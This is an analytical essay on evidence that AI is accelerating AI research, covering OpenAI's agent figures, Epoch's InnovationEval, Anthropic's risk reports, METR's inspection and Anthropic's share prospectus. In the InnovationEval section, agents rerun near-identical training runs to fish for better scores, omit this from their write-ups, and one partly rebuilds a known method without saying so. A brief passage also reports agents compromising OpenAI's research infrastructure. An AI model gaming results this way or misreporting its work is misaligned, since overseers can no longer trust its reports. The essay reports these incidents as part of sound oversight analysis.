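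OpenAI published newer figures on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of these longer tasks. OpenAI cautioned that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices could explain part of the improvement. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

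OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the company's own measures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code and experiments as outputs. Researchers do produce these, but they may or may not lead to a better model. The report also includes an overall index of model capability, which is closer to what outsiders need to know.

The November interviews and survey give mixed evidence for OpenAI's claim. Researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had begun releasing in September, they credited people. But they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The median of 101 survey respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though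 the trade was hypothetical.

### OpenAI's caveats and what became of them

OpenAI did not claim that its research was 3.1 times as fast, or give any other estimate of the acceleration. It wrote that bottlenecks would probably keep the overall pace of progress from matching these measures. About the acceleration itself, it said only that the data fit a widespread impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes a similar caution from OpenAI in July, that measures of adoption "do not measure research progress on their own".

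Some readers missed these distinctions within days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in Fortune that agents were producing "more than three days of research output" per human workday. He also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, but OpenAI had said that attendance fell at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them. Tunguz called the runtime figure OpenAI's "3x claim". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported the figure correctly and objected that 3.1 times the agent runtime need not produce 3.1 times the science.

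OpenAI used the 3.1 figure again in *The work now within reach*, an essay for businesses. The figure appears soon after the essay explains that subscriptions and usage-based pricing let customers spend more as they find more value. The essay repeats that people still set the research priorities. But heavy use by OpenAI's own experts advertises the agents whether or not research gets faster. This is a reason to give the input measures less weight than the success rates, which are less effective as advertising.

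Other parts of the September post are hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, and that it had paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. It also reported that it had restricted work on Astra in August because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI examined, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A regulator could conclude that restricting one model hardly slows a company down. However, Kahn reported that evidence of another incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed, had emerged days earlier.

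### The proposal for mandatory tracking

OpenAI also wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep tracking its own progress publicly even without such a rule, while protecting security and proprietary information. Members of the team behind the post argued that without public tracking, only a few companies would see this progress, and one asked other developers to publish their own data.

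At present nobody can compel companies to disclose most of this information. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A legal duty to disclose it would make it harder for a company to publish only when its results are good. It would also spare a company that is open about its research from being the only one to reveal useful facts to its rivals.

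The proposal would place a burden on OpenAI, which makes it more credible than a general statement in favour of transparency. The size of that burden depends on details the post leaves open. If each company chose its own measures, one could report agent runtime and another lines of code, and outsiders could not compare them. A useful rule would fix the definitions in advance, require success rates as well as usage, and let a third party check a sample of the tasks. Without these requirements, companies would report more regularly but would still be assessing themselves.

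### InnovationEval

A month after OpenAI's announcement, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported much less impressive early results from an outside test. The test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, measures whether AI can carry out a research project from start to finish. An agent must invent a training technique that improves on a strong existing method by as much as a recent human invention did. It has to think of the idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

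The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. With many earlier techniques, a model learns only from whether an attempt passed or failed. In SDPO, the model also sees feedback, such as an error message, and works out what it would have written had it seen that feedback first. It is then trained to write this without the feedback.

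Epoch gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch scored each agent by the share of SDPO's gain over the existing method it achieved. For instance, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and part of its score came from outside the rules. When Epoch compared methods after similar running times and counted only the permitted part, Sol achieved 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

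Both agents made their work sound better than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical run. Both agents recognised in their records that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

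Owen and Bye do not know whether the agents were cheating or confused. Either way, a person has to check everything such an agent reports, which takes up some of the time the agent saves. False reports could also inflate OpenAI's success rates, because a classifier that relied on an agent's own account would count some failures as successes. However, OpenAI says it used only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

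Knowing the answer helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, and that AI is far from automating AI research, though progress has been exceptionally fast.

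InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, and two models attempted it without prior knowledge. The standard is also high, because SDPO was a success that its inventors chose to publish, and many human projects end with nothing worth publishing. An ordinary intern with the same computing power would probably not have matched it either.

### Why both findings can be true

OpenAI claims that its system performs well-defined tasks with a person directing it, whereas Epoch gave its agents an open problem and no direction. An agent could be very useful for running experiments a researcher has designed and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

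Other tests show a similar divide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at backing out of dead ends. Agents do well when a project has a clear score, as they did in Anthropic's AI safety experiment. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had 18 models compete to make training a small language model more efficient. Fable 5, which made no progress on Epoch's task, closed 82% of the gap to the human record, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests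 of AI research cover only narrow tasks like these, where success is easy to verify.

Within InnovationEval, the run in which Fable 5 had the SDPO paper comes closest to contradicting OpenAI's claim. Implementing a published method is a fairly well-defined task that a research intern might well be given. But Fable 5 is Anthropic's model, and nobody corrected it when it went wrong. Epoch had not asked OpenAI's model, Astra, to reproduce SDPO.

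Only results from the kind of work OpenAI described could contradict its claim. Someone could draw a random sample of well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher two to five days, let researchers direct the agents as they normally do, and have other people judge the results without knowing who or what did the work. The claim would be wrong if the agents failed at most of these tasks, or if directing them took the researchers as long as doing the work themselves. OpenAI has the records to try a version of this test, but it would need to set the pass mark before looking at the results.

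## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's inspection

Anthropic wrote its June essay for general readers, who would be impressed by a high figure for research acceleration. The company also publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case about how dangerous its current models are. A high figure counts against it there, so if Anthropic ever understates its acceleration, a risk report is a likely place to do it. The August 2026 report is unusually good evidence because Anthropic wrote public and private versions and let METR read the private one.

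### The acceleration threshold

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules about dangerous models. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

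Both conditions require judgement about when AI began to contribute "much" and which earlier period of sustained progress was the fastest. Choosing a faster period as the baseline lowers the multiple. The second condition is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause.

The policy also leaves much of the response to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the policy's third version. Crossing the threshold would probably hurt Anthropic most by taking away its easiest argument, that its models are not capable enough to set off runaway progress. It would then have to argue that its safeguards can cope with models that might be capable enough. Crossing the threshold would also give a strong argument to anyone who wants regulation or a slowdown. Anthropic makes the estimate itself, and it would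 avoid these consequences with an estimate of 1.9 but not with one of 2.1.

### The February report and its survey of 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February contains an argument of the easier kind. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could no longer show this with tests, because the model scored near the top on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them, among other things, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

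METR published its review on May 8, more than two months after the report. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and its own research had shown that people judge such things badly. As an example of the sample size problem, if 15 randomly chosen employees all answer no, up to about 18% of their colleagues could still think yes, at the 95% confidence level.

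METR also found that one of the 16 had left one question unanswered, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". This barely changes the statistics and could easily have been a clerical error, but it favoured the company, and an outside reviewer had to point it out.

METR's more important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which relied on whether AI could replace a researcher. METR replied that AI could speed up research a lot well before it replaced anyone. For example, a model that can't replace any one researcher may still save all of them hours a day.

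METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

In its June essay, four months after the February report, Anthropic used a staff survey for the opposite purpose, as evidence that AI was greatly speeding up its work. The two surveys are compatible because they concerned different models, and because a tool can quadruple someone's output without being able to do their job alone. But METR's doubts about how well people answer such questions apply to both surveys, and in each case Anthropic used the staff's opinions to support its point.

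### Two versions of the August estimate

The next risk report came out in mid-August and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. One of them, the unreleased "Model 2", appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but was not slowing its development work in general. The company also raised its estimate of a separate risk, that its models would act against people's wishes when the stakes are high, from "very low" to "low".

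In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate the speedup implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". These details come from Brinsa, but METR similarly wrote in its own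 summary that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. METR later estimated the speedup in Anthropic's benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate were about as uncertain, there would be roughly a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance somewhat, but "not yet" is still a confident description of nearly even odds.

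Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, and the company did say that its confidence had fallen. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the guess was to the threshold. Speedups of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet" a factor of 2, but they warrant very different levels of concern.

Anthropic was similarly unspecific in September. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the technical document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5. That minimum is also consistent with a best guess just under 2.

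### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR studied internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw measurements from different phases of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

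The records included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Outsiders normally see only launch dates, but a model may have been helping with research for months before its launch, or may never be launched.

METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to use them. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. Interviews could help METR interpret the scores, but the interviewees worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information, although METR got more than it had expected.

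METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The split would not have changed the estimate of acceleration, but it bears on whether safety research is keeping up, and Anthropic's account of it remains unchecked.

### How Anthropic's index measures progress

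The main public evidence in METR's assessment is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmark results into one score. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A simple average would not work, because developers stop using old benchmarks once models master them and few models have been tested on every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

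In a common form of this theory, a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, one more unit of ability raises a model's success rate from 50% to 73% if its ability matches the task's difficulty, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% if its ability is already four units higher. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

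To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the scores over time, fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, and divides the later line's slope by the earlier one's. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9, which is METR's main estimate. At that ratio, Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate.

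| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| The index with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Developers may tune their models to benchmarks to different degrees |
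| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them | Part of the evidence is secret |

The range in the second row is wide because ability has no natural unit. The analyst has to assume how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. Mastering the hardest tasks is a small advance if they are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. Recent models' scores depend mainly on hard tasks, so the assumption affects the recent slope most.

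METR offers two possible reasons the figure is much lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been better than its scores suggested. In that case, the later rise would look steeper than it was, and Anthropic would be well below its threshold. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined trend the less reliable one.

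The result depended heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Distinguishing a single jump from a lasting change of pace requires scores from later models. Those models were internal, and their scores supported a lasting change. According to Mowshowitz, they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Outsiders who relied on public models therefore lacked the best evidence for telling the two explanations apart.

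The policy's wording adds further doubt because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If AI already made research 10% faster during METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would mean 2.09 times the rate without AI, which is above the threshold. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 10% faster than that baseline without AI's help, the ratio would be 1.73.

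AECI also measures only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks and considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

### AI's share of the acceleration

Faster progress counts towards the threshold only if AI is a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

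The 80% is a subjective judgement, and the reasons for it are among the material Anthropic removed from the published assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli attributes much of the speedup to the computing power Anthropic uses for research, which METR's confidence about training compute does not address.

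Whether the 80% figure puts Anthropic over the threshold depends on how the policy is read. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then fall short if the policy requires AI to double progress by itself, but would have reached the threshold if the policy requires only that total progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, although she has not seen the unredacted assessment.

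METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon. For now, the acceleration comes mostly from people working with AI.

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A few very high answers can raise an average well above what most people reported. For example, if nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the mean is 12. Employees can also become much faster at their own work while the company's overall progress speeds up much less, for the reasons given in Cotra's conversion.

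### The redactions

METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its assessment, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a table in the assessment, METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

These cuts remove most of the information an outsider would need to check the conclusions. An estimate of algorithmic progress would help separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computing power, and details about bottlenecks would help show whether the acceleration will continue. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

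Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster.

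This is a reasonable argument for some of the cuts. A rival that learned which parts of Anthropic's research had sped up most, and what still held the rest back, would know where to spend its money. Secrecy might also be good for safety, since a faster rival would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could make the same argument, and only Anthropic and METR can see which cuts it justifies.

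Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and he wants Congress to see the full report. METR described the secret evidence more cautiously, writing that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. The secret evidence persuaded most of the team that progress had roughly doubled, but apparently even people who had seen all of it remained unsure.

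### METR's own incentives

Because outsiders cannot check the evidence, METR's independence matters more than usual. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but gave it free tokens to use Anthropic's models, which METR spent mostly on analysing data. Such arrangements are regular for METR, which says that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens save METR money, but access matters much more to it, because it could not inspect a company that refused, however much money it had.

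METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR also has some incentive to report more acceleration, because it has raised money to study the danger. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of about $71 million, partly to track recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Updates*. However, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

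METR's record with Anthropic is the best evidence that access has not made it compliant. It rejected the reasoning of the February report and caught the miscounted answer. In November it said that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold by July, although Anthropic had told the public that it had not. A reviewer mainly concerned with keeping its access could easily have left these points out. Dependence on access could still affect what METR asks for, including its decision not to request the unreleased models, and that would be much harder to detect.

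### Concealment, uncertainty or trade secrets

The August report comes close to meeting the standard of evidence for concealment because outsiders, unusually, know some of what the company wrote in private. If Brinsa's account is accurate, Anthropic thought it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 but told the public only that it had not yet reached that level. Trade secrecy cannot explain the difference, because the words "plausibly above 2" would not reveal any method to a rival.

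Honest uncertainty partly explains what Anthropic published. Its best guess was below 2, it suspected that this was too high, and METR's later work confirmed that nobody could estimate the figure precisely. But that uncertainty was a reason to publish a range. Anthropic told its private readers that the guess could be too high or too low, while it gave the public a conclusion that suited the company, with a warning that it was less sure than before.

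Several facts count against a deliberate plan to mislead. METR's inspection began on August 12, two days before Axios reported on the public version, so Anthropic probably knew when it published that METR would be able to compare the public and private versions. Anthropic could have used its right of redaction to keep the private wording out of METR's review, but evidently did not. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. By autumn Anthropic was also telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

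The most likely explanation, and a less sinister one, is that Anthropic's estimate fell almost exactly on a threshold it preferred not to cross, and it described the estimate in a way that kept it below the threshold. On the available evidence, this was a mild understatement. It mattered because the policy attaches consequences to that threshold and the public had no other information to rely on for nearly twelve weeks. During that period, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the company for revealing much that it did not have to, on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

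The redactions in November are harder to judge. They removed technical details that a competitor could plausibly use, and Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was worse for the company than its own August statement. Both facts fit the stated motive. But the same cuts removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and that attribution is the part of the threshold Anthropic could most easily dispute. A second reviewer who had full access and did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill could say whether those reasons had to stay secret. Anthropic could have published a summary of them that left out the methods but included, for example, how many of its recent technical advances came from AI.

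## Anthropic's share prospectus and securities law

On October 26, 2026, ten weeks after the August risk report, Anthropic described its research acceleration again in a registration statement (Form S-1) filed publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. The main part of a registration statement is the prospectus, which sets out a company's finances, plans and risks for potential investors. SEC staff review the document and can ask for changes, but they do not vouch for it. The front page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The main safeguard is that investors can sue if the company misleads them.

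### Liability for a misleading prospectus

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required, or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described a company's liability under this section as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors, the executives who signed the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they took reasonable care.

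A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. A large acceleration in research would probably be material. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic's ability to pay for these depends partly on how fast its models improve.

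The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids materially misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not the company is listed, so it can apply to an essay on a company's website. But investors who sue under the rule must prove that they relied on the statement and that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. An honest mistake in Anthropic's June essay would therefore carry little legal risk, while the same mistake in the prospectus could be very expensive.

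Damages under Section 11 are broadly the difference between what buyers paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when they sued or sold. Anthropic completed its offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). If the shares fell 10% below that price and a misstatement caused the whole fall, damages could reach about $9.4 billion. Anthropic could reduce the amount by proving that the fall had other causes.

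### Publicity before an offering

Section 5 of the same act restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Before the company publicly files, it may not offer shares to the general public. After filing and until the registration takes effect, it may make written offers only through a prospectus that meets the legal requirements, with some exceptions. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it never mentions them.

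Several rules protect certain kinds of publicity before an offering. Rule 135 permits a bare notice that an offering is coming. Anthropic used it on June 1, when it announced its confidential draft without giving a price or a number of shares. Rule 169 lets a company new to the market keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, but does not cover forecasts. Rule 163A protects most publicity that appears more than 30 days before the public filing and does not mention the offering. Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement almost five months before it filed, so these limits probably had little effect on the essay.

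A company that breaks the rules may have to delay its offering, and buyers can demand their money back for up to a year. Google faced this risk in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its shares went on sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the founders' remarks subject to the same liability as its financial statements.

The limits also make a company's silence harder to interpret. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings on November 5. Lawyers usually advise a company to say little at that stage of an offering, whatever it thinks of the findings. But the rules do not require total silence, and Sam McCandlish publicly defended the redactions.

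### Forecasts and opinions

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a forecast by a company that already reports to the SEC if the company identified it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Section 27A(b)(2)(D) of the Securities Act excludes initial public offerings from this protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it for what it told buyers about future models. Judges may still find that a specific warning kept a forecast from misleading anyone. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the protection for new forecasts unconnected with the offering, so its next predictions about acceleration will carry less legal risk than those in the prospectus.

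Estimates of acceleration are also partly opinions, and the Supreme Court ruled on opinions in registration statements in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over some of them. The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out what it knows about the opinion's basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

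The distinction matters for statements like the one in the August risk report, where Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace but wrote privately that it plausibly had. If a company put such a statement in a prospectus, investors could accept that the opinion was sincere and still argue that they needed to know about the private doubt.

### What Anthropic told investors

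In the original filing, Anthropic presented acceleration as both a plan and a danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Under "risk factors", where a company lists what could go wrong, Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

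Anthropic then changed its account twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares the versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Public risk report | Leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Original S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
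| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, had designated no current model as exceeding it, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
| November 9 | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

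The words "may imminently meet" date from November 2, and Anthropic replaced them eight days later. It had based them on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, adds that Anthropic was still assessing the data. The company also wrote that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

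On November 6, between the two amendments, Cotra published her reading that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later for a different reason. Cotra relied on the doubling that METR had measured over the year to October. Anthropic wrote that it relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough.

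The August statement does not directly contradict either conclusion, because it concerned the models Anthropic had in July. According to Zinner, METR noted that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic could therefore have been right in August and Cotra right in November. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's determination, because the company redacted its forecasts for future models. Zinner also found that Anthropic had not specified which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

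As of November 12, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company seems to have disclosed it first in the document where an omission carried the greatest legal risk. That suggests the law had some effect, but METR had published its findings only five days before the second amendment, which may have mattered as much.

The news about the threshold does not seem to have deterred investors. On November 17, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day it set final terms of 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which raised the offering's value by about a third compared with the earlier plan at the midpoint of its price range. Many things affect demand for shares, so this does not show that investors welcomed the news. But if Anthropic had been reluctant to admit crossing the threshold in August,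 it probably had more to fear from regulators and the public than from investors.

### Warnings as legal insurance

Anthropic devoted 93 of the original filing's 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the word counts at about 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The dangers include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

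Such warnings are weaker evidence of alarm than they appear. A company that omits a risk may owe its investors billions if the risk materializes, while an unnecessary warning costs it almost nothing, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic nevertheless played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's statement that it had met a defined threshold is more informative to outsiders, because most companies could not say the same in their own filings.

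### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The federal appeals court for California and other western states considered this problem in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021). In March 2018, staff at Google, which Alphabet owns, discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data on the social network Google+ to outside developers for about three years. According to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would probably draw regulators' attention immediately.

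Alphabet had already told investors that security failures could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it wrote that its risk factors had not materially changed, and did not mention the flaw. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, but an appeals court revived its central part. The judges reasoned that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already occurred. They decided only that the shareholders had a valid claim, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 before trial.

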